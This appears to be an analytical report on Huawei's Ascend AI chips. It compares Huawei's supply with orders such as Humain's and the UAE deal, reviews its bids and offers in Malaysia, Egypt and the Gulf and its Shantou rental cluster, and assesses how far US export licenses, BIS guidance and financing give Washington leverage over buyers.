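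By 2028 Huawei could fill mid-sized orders more easily. In the higher case, 10 percent of its output would cover Humain's program almost twice. But the largest orders would also grow in computing power if buyers kept ordering the same number of chips. Epoch AI assumes that Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's main product in 2028, will have the computing power of about 9.6 H100s. An order for 500,000 would then equal 4.8 million H100s, nearly five times Huawei's output from Chinese HBM and 2.4 times its output in the higher case.

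The results depend most on how much Beijing lets Huawei export and which foreign chips Huawei has to replace. Raising the export share from 5 to 25 percent multiplies the supply by five, and leaving out American-run data centers cuts the UAE deal to a fifth of its size. The model of Nvidia chip matters almost as much. Rubin, which Nvidia is introducing this year, has about 8.8 times the computing power of an H100, so an order of Rubins provides 2.6 times as much computing power as the same number of B300s.

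Uncertainty about Huawei's output matters less. Even at the upper end of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, where Huawei's output is 6 percent of Nvidia's, the UAE deal would require about 1.4 times Huawei's total output.

Huawei would need roughly one year of output to match the memory bandwidth of 500,000 B300s, and almost two years to match their arithmetic performance. But if the 910C delivers only 60 percent of an H100's performance, as DeepSeek's researchers found, a buyer would need a third more 910Cs than these calculations imply.

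### The foreign memory in exported 910Cs

A 910C sold abroad is a bigger loss to China than its share of total output implies, because each one contains eight stacks of foreign HBM from a stockpile that Huawei cannot legally refill. With one package in five failing, 25,000 working 910Cs would use up 250,000 stacks. Replacing their computing power with accelerators that use Chinese HBM would take about 39,000 Ascend 950DTs, a sixth of the number Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to support in 2026. Exporting 10 percent of Huawei's total computing power as 910Cs would take 111,000 of them, about a quarter of the year's supply.

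The 950PR would be easier for Huawei to replace, because it appears to use ordinary memory. About 39,000 950PRs would give Malaysia the same arithmetic speed as 25,000 910Cs and 78 percent of the bandwidth, for about 14 percent more money at September prices. They would also be easier to program. But Deccan Chronicle links Malaysia's interest in the 910C to limited production of the 950 line. That is hard to reconcile with Huawei's reported plan to make 750,000 950PRs this year, unless "limited" is relative to Chinese demand. If production is behind plan, Huawei has fewer accelerators for all its customers, and foreign buyers will depend even more on the 910C.

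## What Huawei has and has not deployed outside China

Huawei has offered Ascend accelerators to buyers in at least five countries since 2025, but no completed sale is publicly known. Its best prospects are Malaysia, which is preparing one national AI system with Chinese technology and another with American technology, and Egypt, where Huawei has bid to supply 2,008 chips. Foreign customers can rent Ascends, but the only cluster known to serve them is on the Chinese coast.

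Eric Xu said in September 2026 that Huawei was sending some chips to several countries. But three weeks earlier, Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, had reported that Huawei had been trying to sell Ascends abroad for more than a year without completing a deal. Xu may have been counting test units, chips in Huawei's own overseas data centers, or small sales that reporters had missed. He named no country or customer, so nobody outside the company can check his statement.

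### Malaysia

In May 2025 Teo Nie Ching, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, announced a national AI system that would run on 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips. Officials withdrew the remarks within a day and gave no reason. The investment ministry later described the system as a private venture that the government was not supporting. A Huawei spokesman said the company had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and the government had bought none, Malay Mail reported. This denial is fairly strong evidence that Huawei had delivered none there by then, but it covers only sales and would be true even if Huawei had installed its own chips in a Malaysian data center.

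The Next Web puts the system at 3,000 chips, while Malay Mail puts it at 3,000 servers, which would typically hold eight chips each, or 24,000 in total. Even the larger figure would have been 3 percent of the 800,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates Huawei made that year.

Huawei's chips came up again in September 2026, when Malaysia's government was seriously considering the 910C for a national AI cloud with a budget of 2 billion ringgit. It had not signed a deal. Telekom Malaysia, a state-linked company, had won a public tender to run the project. The company already uses Huawei technology in its cloud, but its current AI computing service runs on Nvidia chips.

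The Malaysian government's main motive was control over its own data, including military and intelligence files. Under the US Cloud Act, American courts can order American technology companies to hand over data they store abroad. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told university students in April that he did not consider the law reasonable, but asked, "how does one argue with President Trump?"

The Cloud Act is a good reason to avoid American cloud companies, but it does little to justify buying Chinese chips. It applies to companies that hold a customer's data, and Nvidia doesn't hold the data its chips process in somebody else's data center. Telekom Malaysia could run Nvidia chips itself, as it already does, without letting an American company hold the data. Other considerations probably mattered too, such as Huawei's discounts, its existing business with Telekom Malaysia, or a wish to depend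 less on American suppliers.

American officials told Malaysian officials they were worried about Huawei equipment handling intelligence, including intelligence that other governments share with Malaysia. Some also complained that American companies had not had a fair chance in the tender. Anwar's government began discussing a second process in which Nvidia could compete more directly.

Huawei was offering Malaysia training as well as hardware. On September 8, a day after Bloomberg reported the government's interest in the 910C, Communications Minister Fahmi Fadzil welcomed Huawei's plan to train 30,000 Malaysians in AI and develop 200 local partners over three years, according to Xinhua's *China-Malaysia partnership keeps AI goals on track, says official* (2026). Training engineers on Huawei's software could create demand for its Ascend chips later, whatever chips Malaysia buys now.

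#### The plan for two systems

In late October Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called Anwar and said Washington wanted American companies to take part. Bloomberg reported the call on December 9, in a story that Free Malaysia Today ran as *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026). According to a longer summary in Chinese by ifeng, Rubio compared the project to Malaysia's second 5G network, which Malaysia let Huawei join after the Swedish company Ericsson had won the contract. He told Anwar that if Malaysia could make room for a Chinese company in the 5G network, it should make room for American companies in the AI project.

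Trump and Anwar announced the American part of the project on November 18. According to Stan (2026), in *‘Whoever wins SI wins’*, a White House fact sheet said that an American consortium would build a sovereign cloud for Malaysia's government but did not name its members. Several of the technology deals in the fact sheet were intentions or offers, not signed contracts. Malaysia's communications regulator was similarly cautious, saying that the United States intended to provide $50 million in financing, along with technical help and training, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Offers $50 Million to Support Malaysia's Sovereign AI Cloud Initiative* (2026).

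By December Malaysia was preparing to build two separate systems. Rubio proposed a group led by IBM for the American one, with Nvidia and Amazon Web Services as members. Bloomberg's sources said American limits on chip exports would not affect the American system. They also said Malaysian officials were unhappy with the request but planned to go along with it because of the $50 million.

That is about a tenth of the project's budget. If all of it went to Nvidia's B300s at $40,000 each, it would buy 1,250 chips, which together would have about a fifth of the computing power of the 910Cs that the whole budget could buy. It is unclear whether Malaysia will use some of its own budget for the American system. If it does, it will have less to spend with Huawei.

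Malaysia originally designed a single platform for all government data, including classified files. Officials now have to decide which data each system will hold. The Cloud Act is a concern for anything stored with Amazon or IBM, and Washington objects to storing intelligence on Huawei's equipment, so there is no obvious place for the most sensitive files. If Malaysia keeps them off the Chinese system to satisfy Washington, Huawei could be left with routine work that needs fewer chips.

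The ifeng summary gives no chip model, quantity or delivery date for the Chinese system. Even so, Malaysia is a firmer prospect for Huawei than it was in May 2025, because the project now has a budget and an operator. But the government, which was leaning toward Huawei over Nvidia in September, had decided by December to use both Chinese and American technology.

### Egypt

Huawei's bid in Egypt is for far fewer chips than Malaysia might buy, but its details are much clearer because Bloomberg reviewed documents about it. Huawei responded to a government tender by offering 1,408 Ascend 950s for training models and another 600 chips, either 950s or older 910Bs, for two clusters that would run finished models. It proposed to finish the work in 12 months. Stan identifies the main chip as the 950DT. The training chips would fill exactly 22 of the 64-chip racks used in Huawei's Atlas 950 systems,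 so Huawei had probably worked out a specific configuration.

The data centers would serve the military, surveillance and other parts of the government, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *"هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي* (2026). They would also support a national population database and the civil registry, according to Adeli's *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (2026).

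Together the 2,008 chips have the computing power of 950 to 1,020 H100s, or about 300 B300s. DeepSeek's planned order is 80 times as large. Huawei would have to give a very large discount for its offer to be cheaper than any American alternative, as Adeli thinks it probably is. At the September price in China, the 1,408 training chips would cost about $53 million, compared with about $8 million for B300s with the same arithmetic speed and about $28 million for B300s with the same memory bandwidth.

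The US State Department tried to assemble a counterbid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before Chinese President Xi Jinping arrived in Cairo on September 1. Xi and President Abdel Fattah al-Sissi agreed to expand cooperation on AI. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) reports that Egypt's communications minister met an American group of data center developers after Xi left. Telecompaper's *Egypt meets Heka Data and US consortium over integrated data centre* describes what appears to be the same meeting and says that Heka Data's chairman led the delegation.

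On September 9 Egypt announced plans for a $1 billion, 200-megawatt AI data center that would use Nvidia technology, according to *Η Αίγυπτος θα κατασκευάσει κέντρο δεδομένων ΤΝ αξίας $1 δις* (2026), a report by the Cypriot news agency ΚΥΠΕ based on AFP. The announcement may be a victory for Washington, as Lee treats it, but it does not show that Huawei lost the tender. If each of Huawei's 2,008 chips drew as much power as those in its CloudMatrix systems, together they would need about 3 megawatts, so the Nvidia project is nearly 70 times as large and probably has a different purpose. Egypt could build a large commercial data center with Nvidia chips and still buy a small government system from Huawei. It is also unclear whether the developers' Nvidia project grew out of the State Department's counterbid.

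The Nvidia project may be less certain than the announcement suggests. Humain plans to install about 27,000 Nvidia chips in 84 megawatts of data center capacity in Saudi Arabia. At that ratio, 200 megawatts would power about 64,000 chips, which would cost $2.6 billion at the price of a B300. The $1 billion therefore probably covers the buildings or an early phase.

### Offers in the Gulf, Thailand and elsewhere

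In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had approached potential customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Stan puts the offers at a couple of thousand processors. Huawei offered the 910B, its second-best model at the time, because it was making too few 910Cs. Two thousand 910Bs have the computing power of about 800 H100s. That November, the United States authorized G42 to buy Nvidia chips with about 300 times that computing power. As of Stan's August 2026 report, Huawei's offers had not led to a sale.

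Chinese companies do a lot of other AI business in the Gulf. Lee cites a database of dozens of agreements involving Chinese technology companies in Saudi Arabia and the UAE since 2018, including a 2020 agreement for Huawei to develop AI that reads and processes Arabic. Much of the activity is in surveillance and smart-city projects. The largest contract with a published value is a $206 million joint venture of SenseTime, a facial-recognition company. These agreements show that Gulf governments are willing to work with Chinese companies, so general distrust of China cannot explain why Huawei has not sold Ascend chips there.

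Mark Chen, who runs Huawei Cloud in Latin America, said in June 2026 that the company was studying whether to use the Ascend 950 in its cloud and AI services there. Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, reports that Chen gave no timeline and described the 950 as "still in the early stages" of deployment in China. Chen was talking about chips that Huawei would keep in its own data centers and rent out, although Stan describes this as a study of whether to sell the chips in the region.

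In South Korea Huawei promoted the 950 at an event in 2025, which is marketing and not evidence of a customer.

### Renting Ascends from abroad

Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 cluster service to overseas customers on November 30, 2026, two months after launching it in China. Huawei says the service can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes (TechNode, *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets*, 2026). If outside customers see the same results, training on Ascends would become much less risky.

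Huawei has not disclosed how many chips the service has or named a foreign user. *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (2026), a summary of other reports in the Swiss trade publication IT Reseller, describes demand as strong in Southeast Asia and the UAE. Xu attributes the interest to customers wanting more than one supplier, but he has an obvious reason to describe demand as strong.

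The location of the chips is also unclear. An overseas launch means foreigners can buy the service, but the chips running it could be in China. Huawei Cloud also has data centers abroad, so some 950s may be there. But Chen was still studying the idea for Latin America in June, and Huawei did not expect to supply 950DTs in volume until the end of 2026 or early 2027. Most of the capacity for foreign customers is therefore probably in China for now.

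A separate project in Shantou, a port in southern China, is an example of this arrangement. A cluster of 950DTs began operating there in mid-November at a landing station for China Telecom's undersea cables, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report. Huawei developed the cluster with several other Chinese companies, and Guangdong Tianyima Information Industry operates it. Foreign users send their data to Shantou, the Ascends run a model on it, and the answer goes back over the cable. The project's backers call this "token export".

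Distance is a minor problem for this kind of service. A signal would take about 30 milliseconds to travel from Shantou to Kuala Lumpur and back through a straight fiber, and somewhat longer on a real cable route. A person waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice the delay.

The Shantou cluster cost 1 billion yuan, enough to buy at most 4,000 950DTs at 250,000 yuan each, or perhaps 2,000 if half the money went to buildings, servers and networking. The cluster therefore probably has the computing power of 1,000 to 2,000 H100s, one to two times that of Huawei's bid in Egypt. This is the clearest case of Ascends serving foreign demand, and no chips had to leave China.

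Renting computing capacity in China suits companies that want cheap answers from an existing model. It is a poor substitute for what Malaysia and Egypt want, because users have to send their data to China. A government that worries about American courts reading its files is unlikely to store them in Shantou, and Egypt would have to send its population database or military data abroad. These customers need chips in their own countries, so rented capacity does little to ease the shortage of chips for export.

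The service could matter more to buyers who cannot get American chips at all. IT Reseller mentions speculation that Russia could benefit, because sanctions cut it off from American chips and it has good relations with China. There is no evidence yet that Russian customers are using the service.

### Why no large deployment has appeared

Huawei may have too few chips to export, the US government may be deterring buyers, or buyers may prefer Nvidia. Any one of these would result in the same lack of large Huawei clusters abroad.

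The shortage explains why Huawei's offers are small, but not why it has completed none of them. Two thousand 910Bs were a quarter of a percent of the Ascends Huawei made in 2025, and the Egyptian bid is an even smaller share of its output for 2026. Huawei could have supplied that many chips if a buyer had agreed. The shortage may still have lost Huawei sales indirectly, since in 2025 it was offering the Gulf states an older model just as they were negotiating for Nvidia's newest.

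The evidence for American pressure is mostly timing. Teo's announcement was retracted in less than a day, while David Sacks was presenting it as proof of China's growing reach. Some Trump administration officials thought the retraction showed that their warning about Ascend chips had worked, though the Malaysian investment ministry insisted that the country had the right to set its own policies. In 2026, Malaysia added an American system after Rubio's call, and Egypt announced the Nvidia data center two weeks after reports of the State Department's counterbid.

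But Washington offered Malaysia money and technology in 2026, so that change of plan could reflect a better offer as much as intimidation. Malaysia also kept the Chinese system in its plans, so American pressure can evidently change a deal without ending it.

Prices are better evidence of demand. Huawei has raised its prices in China while reportedly offering Malaysia steep discounts. It would not need to charge foreign buyers less if they wanted Ascends as much as Chinese companies do. Chinese companies probably pay more because they have few alternatives, while Malaysia can buy from Nvidia. Huawei may also be offering Malaysia a lower price to win a first government customer it can name, in which case the discounts should shrink once it has one.

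The decisions of Chinese companies abroad weakly support the same explanation. ByteDance chose Nvidia's chips for Malaysia when it could have asked Huawei for Ascends, but Beijing had told companies to keep their Nvidia hardware outside China, and Huawei had no chips to spare.

The shortage therefore probably limits the size of any foreign order. When Huawei has failed to make small sales, the reason has mostly been competition from American suppliers. Washington has helped those suppliers make better offers by approving exports and, in Malaysia, by adding money.

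None of these cases tests the backfill claim directly, because Washington was not refusing to sell. Egypt was about to get an American counteroffer, Malaysia already had plenty of Nvidia chips, and the Gulf states were on their way to getting export licenses. A direct test needs a buyer that wants many chips and cannot get them from the United States, and Russia comes closest. If Russian data centers turned out to have few Ascends, the most likely explanations would be the shortage or Beijing's caution, since Nvidia cannot legally compete there. If they had tens of thousands, Huawei's spare capacity would be larger than it looks.

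The Egyptian tender could also provide evidence. If Huawei wins but takes much longer than 12 months to deliver, supply is a problem even for very small exports. If it delivers on time, the shortage cannot explain the earlier failures. If Egypt picks a more expensive American bid, politics or the quality of the technology probably decided the tender.

#### What secrecy could hide

A buyer might keep a purchase of Ascends quiet to avoid trouble with Washington, and a military or intelligence agency would probably keep it secret anyway. Two thousand chips drawing 3 megawatts would fit in part of an existing data center. Reporters found out about Huawei's bid in Egypt, but that was a public tender, which produces documents and rivals with a reason to talk. A private sale of the same size could easily go unnoticed.

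Large deployments are much harder to hide. In CloudMatrix systems, 100,000 910Cs would draw about 146 megawatts, and the owner would need a large site, a grid connection and many contractors. That many chips would also be nearly a quarter of the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, at a time when Chinese customers cannot get any. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence that Huawei has not filled an order on the scale of the Gulf projects. It is only weak evidence against orders of one or two thousand chips, and Xu's statement makes a few of those fairly likely.

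### The known cases

The table starts with services already running and ends with Malaysia's withdrawn announcement. None of the cases includes a publicly reported contract for Ascend chips outside China.

| Country | Date | Chip | Quantity | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China (Shantou), for foreign users | November 2026 | 950DT | 4,000 at most, judging by cost | Running |
| Huawei Cloud, location not disclosed | November 30, 2026 | 950 | Not disclosed | Open to overseas customers; none named |
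| Several unnamed countries | September 2026 | Not disclosed | "Quite limited" | Huawei says it is sending some chips |
| Malaysia | September to December 2026 | 910C under consideration in September | Not disclosed | Chinese system in preparation beside an American one; no contract reported |
| Egypt | August 2026 | 950DT, possibly with some 910Bs | 2,008 | Bid, with an American counterbid in preparation; no award known |
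| UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand | 2025 | 910B | A couple of thousand | Offered; no completed sale known |
| Latin America | June 2026 | 950 | None set | Huawei studying use in its own cloud |
| South Korea | 2025 | 950 | None given | Promoted at an event |
| Malaysia | May 2025 | Ascend, model not given | 3,000 chips or 3,000 servers | Announced and withdrawn; Huawei denied any sale |

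## What this means for US leverage over other countries

The United States has strong leverage over buyers who want tens of thousands of accelerators, because Huawei would need years to supply them. The US has much less leverage over governments that want one or two thousand, or that mainly want to keep their data away from American courts. When Washington imposed new license requirements on five countries in November 2026, their officials mostly asked for details and promised to cooperate. Malaysia resisted the most, but its prime minister still accepted part of what Washington wanted.

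### What a buyer gives up by refusing

Leverage here means what a country loses if it refuses American terms and takes its best alternative:

leverage = value of the American offer − value of the best alternative

The first value is the chips' worth to the buyer without any conditions. A government will accept conditions if their total burden is smaller than the difference between the two values, and should refuse them if it is larger. A government that has already agreed to invest in the United States is therefore less likely to accept data center inspections as well.

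The value of buying from Huawei depends on volume, quality, delivery time and legal risk. Suppose Beijing let Huawei export 5 percent of its 2026 output, or 44,000 H100-equivalents a year, and all of it went to Saudi Arabia's Humain. Huawei would need 2.4 years to supply as much computing power as Humain's program with Nvidia, or about three years if every Ascend chip fell as far short of its rated speed as DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C did. Nvidia would be selling much faster chips by then.

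A country can also wait. Governments that did nothing after the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule escaped its import caps four months later without conceding anything. BIS formally repealed the rule only in November 2026, according to Stan. A buyer that waits gets better hardware, since each new generation of Nvidia chips is much faster than the last. But a company that sells AI services may lose its customers in the meantime, while a ministry that wants to digitize its records can usually wait a year.

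Some buyers could order fewer chips, particularly if they only want to run existing models for their own officials, and others could rent chips instead of buying them. An American cloud company keeps control of its chips, so a country that rents from one avoids the import license but gives Washington most of the security it wanted. Renting from Huawei Cloud or the cluster in Shantou avoids American terms but probably means sending data to China. G42 also wants to sell AI services abroad, and its customers would need no license of their own. Washington would still have some influence over them, because G42 depends on Nvidia for its next chips.

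### The instruments

#### Export licenses

BIS can refuse a license, delay it or attach conditions, such as security standards for the building that houses the chips, limits on who may use them, and regular reports. Licenses give Washington the most control when it releases chips in batches, because it can stop the next batch if the buyer breaks the terms. It cannot easily take back chips that have already arrived. Washington gave up this control over the largest Gulf buyer of American chips when it exempted G42 from licensing in July 2026, although it could impose the requirement again.

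#### The warning about Ascends

BIS also tries to make the Chinese alternative less attractive. On May 13, 2025, in BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), the agency warned that anyone who uses an advanced Chinese AI chip may be breaking American law. The argument has four steps:

1. American export rules cover a foreign-made chip if its designers used certain American software, or if its factory used equipment that derives from American technology. BIS thinks this is likely for all advanced Chinese AI chips.
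2. The designer therefore probably needed a license to send its design to the factory, and the factory needed one to send back the finished chips. The involvement of certain blacklisted companies would also require a license.
3. BIS presumes that nobody obtained these licenses, so the chip is probably the product of a violation.
4. General Prohibition 10 bars people from buying, selling, financing, using or servicing an item if they know of such a violation.

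BIS's published warning made it harder for buyers to claim ignorance. It advised them to ask suppliers for proof of both authorizations, which Huawei is very unlikely to have. The only exemption is for people who obtain a chip solely to test or analyze it.

BIS named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, but called the list incomplete. The 950 has a TPP of 8,000, well above the 4,800 threshold, so the warning would apply to Huawei's bid in Egypt as well as to Malaysia's possible purchase of 910Cs. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the guidance as a prohibition that covers both Americans and foreigners, and finds that none of the usual license exceptions apply. Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) similarly concludes that any use effectively requires a license.

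BIS originally announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" could violate US export controls, then removed the phrase during a dispute with Beijing, according to *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power*, a May 2025 Bloomberg report published by Free Malaysia Today. The change was mostly diplomatic, since the guidance is still addressed to companies "in the United States and abroad". Beijing responded that anyone who helped carry out the American measure might violate China's law against foreign sanctions, so a company that does business in both countries faces legal risk whether or not it follows the guidance.

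It is unclear whether BIS has punished anyone under the guidance. No completed sale of Ascends outside China is publicly known, so BIS has had few possible targets there, though companies inside China openly order the chips by the hundred thousand. Malaysia may be the first real test. After Marco Rubio asked Malaysia to include American companies in its AI project, the Chinese system stayed in the plan. If Malaysia builds that system with Ascends and Washington does nothing, other governments will reasonably conclude that they can ignore the warning.

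The threat matters most to buyers who also need American technology, because the penalties include loss of export privileges as well as fines and imprisonment. Losing those privileges would have little effect on a ministry with no American suppliers, but Telekom Malaysia runs its current AI service on Nvidia chips and would need replacements. The prohibition also covers financing and servicing, so a bank or maintenance company with American business might refuse to take part even if the buyer were willing.

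#### The American AI exports program

Washington can also increase its leverage by improving what it offers foreign buyers. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of American companies propose complete packages for foreign buyers, including chips, data center equipment, models, security and applications, and the government supports the packages it selects with diplomacy and finance. The order relied on existing agencies, including the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation, which can provide loans, guarantees, equity and political risk insurance. Exporters must still follow the licensing rules.

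Financing could matter more than chip speed to a poor country. The American plan for Malaysia includes a group led by IBM and $50 million in government financing, though it is not clear that either came through the program. But on a project of that size, a steep discount from Huawei could be worth several times the $50 million.

American officials still present the offer as conditional. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told reporters on December 1, 2026 that only trusted partners would keep access to American technology, according to Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026). He said he looked forward to working with Indonesia and Singapore to export the "American AI Superintelligence Stack". (Trump ordered in September that officials promote the word "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".)

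### What Washington has obtained

The public terms are much more specific about money and chip numbers than about security.

| Country | What it accepted | What it got or expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UAE | Financing American data centers at least as large as those it builds at home; aligning its security rules with American ones; American companies running four-fifths of the chips | Up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year under the preliminary deal; no license requirement for G42 since July 2026 |
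| Saudi Arabia | Security and reporting requirements for Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s under the first authorization |
| Qatar | American companies running two-thirds of the chips | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 |
| Malaysia | Permits for re-exporting American AI chips since July 2025; an American system beside the Chinese one | Continued imports, now under license; an offer of $50 million |
| Singapore | American inspections of companies that use the chips | Talks on continued "trusted access" |

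The clearest concession involving Huawei came before any of these deals. In December 2023 G42's chief executive said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not keep working with its American partners otherwise. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the following April. The United States had extended its license requirement to the Gulf shortly before G42's announcement, so if strict terms drove buyers to Huawei, G42 should have moved toward Huawei. But G42 was choosing between suppliers of very different size, and a ministry that needs 2,000 chips might have chosen differently.

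It is harder to say how much of the promised investment was due to chips. Gulf funds were already investing heavily in the United States, and the same relationships also involved tariffs, weapons and diplomacy.

Singapore's experience raises doubts about what inspections achieve. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that BIS officials visited Megaspeed in June 2025 to check its goods, documents and compliance. More than a year later, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its blacklist, along with several other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Either the inspectors missed something or the evidence came later. An inspector can count the chips in a building fairly easily, but would have trouble finding out who has been using them remotely.

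### The case for strict terms

The argument that the United States should ask a lot in return for its chips starts with the shortage of alternatives. China can supply only small orders, so a country that wants to be a center for AI computing has to buy from American suppliers. Chinese cloud companies cannot easily make up for the shortage either. McGuire reported in December 2025 that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centers as their Chinese competitors, and that Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027.

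Anti-diversion terms also place little burden on an honest buyer. A data center that serves local hospitals loses little by keeping records of its customers and letting inspectors count its chips. A buyer that refuses such terms may be planning to serve the customers Washington is worried about, in which case losing the sale does less harm.

These terms can even make backfilling slightly harder, because Chinese companies that lose diverted Nvidia chips need more of Huawei's Ascends at home.

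This argument supports asking for security terms much better than it supports asking for everything at once. A government might accept inspections, investment promises and limits on Chinese tenants one by one, and still find that together they outweigh the value of the chips. The argument also holds only if buyers who comply get their chips. In late November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipments of AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro told customers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026). Nvidia has not made clear whether the halt is temporary. If it covers every buyer in those countries, as the notices suggest, even a company that met every American condition has lost its delivery.

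### The case for easier terms

Opponents of strict terms, such as David Sacks, warn that these terms send buyers to Huawei, giving it revenue, users and influence. The revenue argument is weak while the shortage lasts, because Huawei would earn less from exporting a chip at a discount than from selling it at home.

The users Huawei could gain abroad are a better reason to worry. Semafor noted that Malaysia would be the first foreign government known to choose Chinese accelerators over American ones. Huawei could cite Malaysia when selling to other governments, and engineers who learn its software in Kuala Lumpur could use it elsewhere. These benefits don't require large volumes, and they would still help Huawei when it has more chips to sell.

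Huawei can also weaken American leverage without delivering any chips. Malaysia got an offer of American money after it considered the 910C, and the State Department started preparing a counterbid in Egypt after Huawei made its offer. Other governments can see that an offer from Huawei improves the American terms. Huawei can make such offers to many countries at once, even though it could supply only a few of them. Governments can use these offers as leverage only for small orders, since US officials would not believe that Abu Dhabi could replace 500,000 Nvidia chips with Ascends.

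In the longer term, US leverage may also depend on whether other countries trust it as a supplier. When Teo Nie Ching announced the Malaysian Ascend system in 2025, she warned that the country risked becoming "perpetual consumers of technologies defined by others", according to the news site Domino Theory. The same article describes European fears that Trump could order American cloud companies to cut off service. A government with such fears may pay extra for a second supplier as insurance. If so, sudden changes in American policy make Huawei's chips somewhat more valuable, even though they are inferior.

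But Domino Theory also shows how much Malaysia had at stake. Nvidia and its local partner YTL, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had announced projects there worth about $21 billion. Oracle's alone could hold up to 131,000 Nvidia processors. At the 910C's September 2026 price, 3,000 Ascends would cost about $49 million. Even a Malaysian government that valued independence very highly would hesitate to risk those projects for 3,000 Ascends.

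### The comparison with telecom networks

People who fear that Huawei's AI chips will spread abroad can point to its success in telecom. By 2020 Huawei had roughly 30 percent of the world market for telecom equipment, more than any other company. American officials spent years asking allies to remove that equipment from their networks, and many refused or took a long time to agree.

Huawei was in a very different position then:

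- **Supply.** TSMC made its most advanced chips until 2020, and Huawei bought about $11 billion of components and services from American companies in 2018. In February 2020 it said it had 91 commercial 5G contracts and had shipped more than 600,000 5G antenna units. It has no publicly known foreign contract for Ascends.
- **Quality.** Many operators considered Huawei's 5G equipment at least as good as Ericsson's or Nokia's. For AI chips, a buyer gives up both speed and mature software.
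- **Price.** Huawei could sell cheaply and in volume, with support from Chinese state banks. China Development Bank gave it a $10 billion credit line for foreign customers in 2004 and later raised it to $30 billion. Credit doesn't help a buyer if Huawei has no chips to deliver.
- **Competition.** The United States had no large maker of mobile base stations to offer instead. In AI chips, it has the market leader.

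Telecom customers were also harder to win back. Early 5G equipment worked closely with an operator's existing 4G network, so operators with Huawei 4G had a strong reason to buy its 5G too. An AI data center replaces its accelerators every few years, and its owner can move an openly available model to another company's chips with some engineering work. Software written for Huawei's Ascend chips would be harder to move, but few organizations outside China have any.

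Huawei still has some of its old advantages. It knows the telecom companies that now run national AI projects, it trains local engineers, and the Chinese government can help with credit. It also started small in telecom. It began selling abroad in the late 1990s, often in places that larger suppliers neglected, and took more than a decade to become the market leader. The 2,000-chip offers of 2025 and 2026 could be an early stage of a similar rise for its Ascend chips. The telecom comparison is therefore a poor guide to what Huawei can do in 2027, but a repeat of that success is a more reasonable concern for the 2030s, provided that China solves its memory problem.

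### How five countries responded in November 2026

The November 2026 license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is the closest thing so far to a test of whether stricter terms drive countries to Huawei.

Malaysia has the most to lose. Its data center industry has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021 (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), carrying a Reuters report). Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on November 18 that operators should comply with the US rules, and that the government would inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements once it knew them. He said Malaysia had seen no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips. By December 1 he was asking Washington for the names of companies that import Nvidia's chips, because Malaysia lacked the customer records it needed to enforce the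 rules (The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026)).

The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that on the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament he would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. He would not accept a condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He said "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries, which comes close to admitting that the alternative is poor. But the condition he accepted mainly restricts American companies, and he refused the one that would have driven away Malaysia's Chinese investors.

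Singapore could more easily cooperate. Tham reports that the country accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 but used only 1 percent of the chips, since most went straight to other countries. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore could manage the loss of that trade and was more concerned about chips for local users. He offered to help American officials carry out checks, though he said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. On November 17, a day after the announcement, the two governments agreed to work on arrangements for continued access. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government statement stressing the country's international reputation, which probably matters more to Singapore than any one company's chip orders.

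Indonesia announced three measures on November 27: a common position among its ministries, stronger checks on data center customers, and talks with Washington. Communications Minister Meutya Hafid urged operators to find out who their customers are and what they use the computing power for. She pointed out that exports remain possible under license and that most AI services Indonesians use fall outside the rule.

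Thailand's central bank expected the US chip curbs to have a limited impact, according to Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026). The finance ministry said chips might take longer to obtain but saw no reason to panic, according to Posttoday's *สันติธาร ชี้สหรัฐคุมชิป AI* (2026). It also thought the rule would help Thailand put its data center industry in order.

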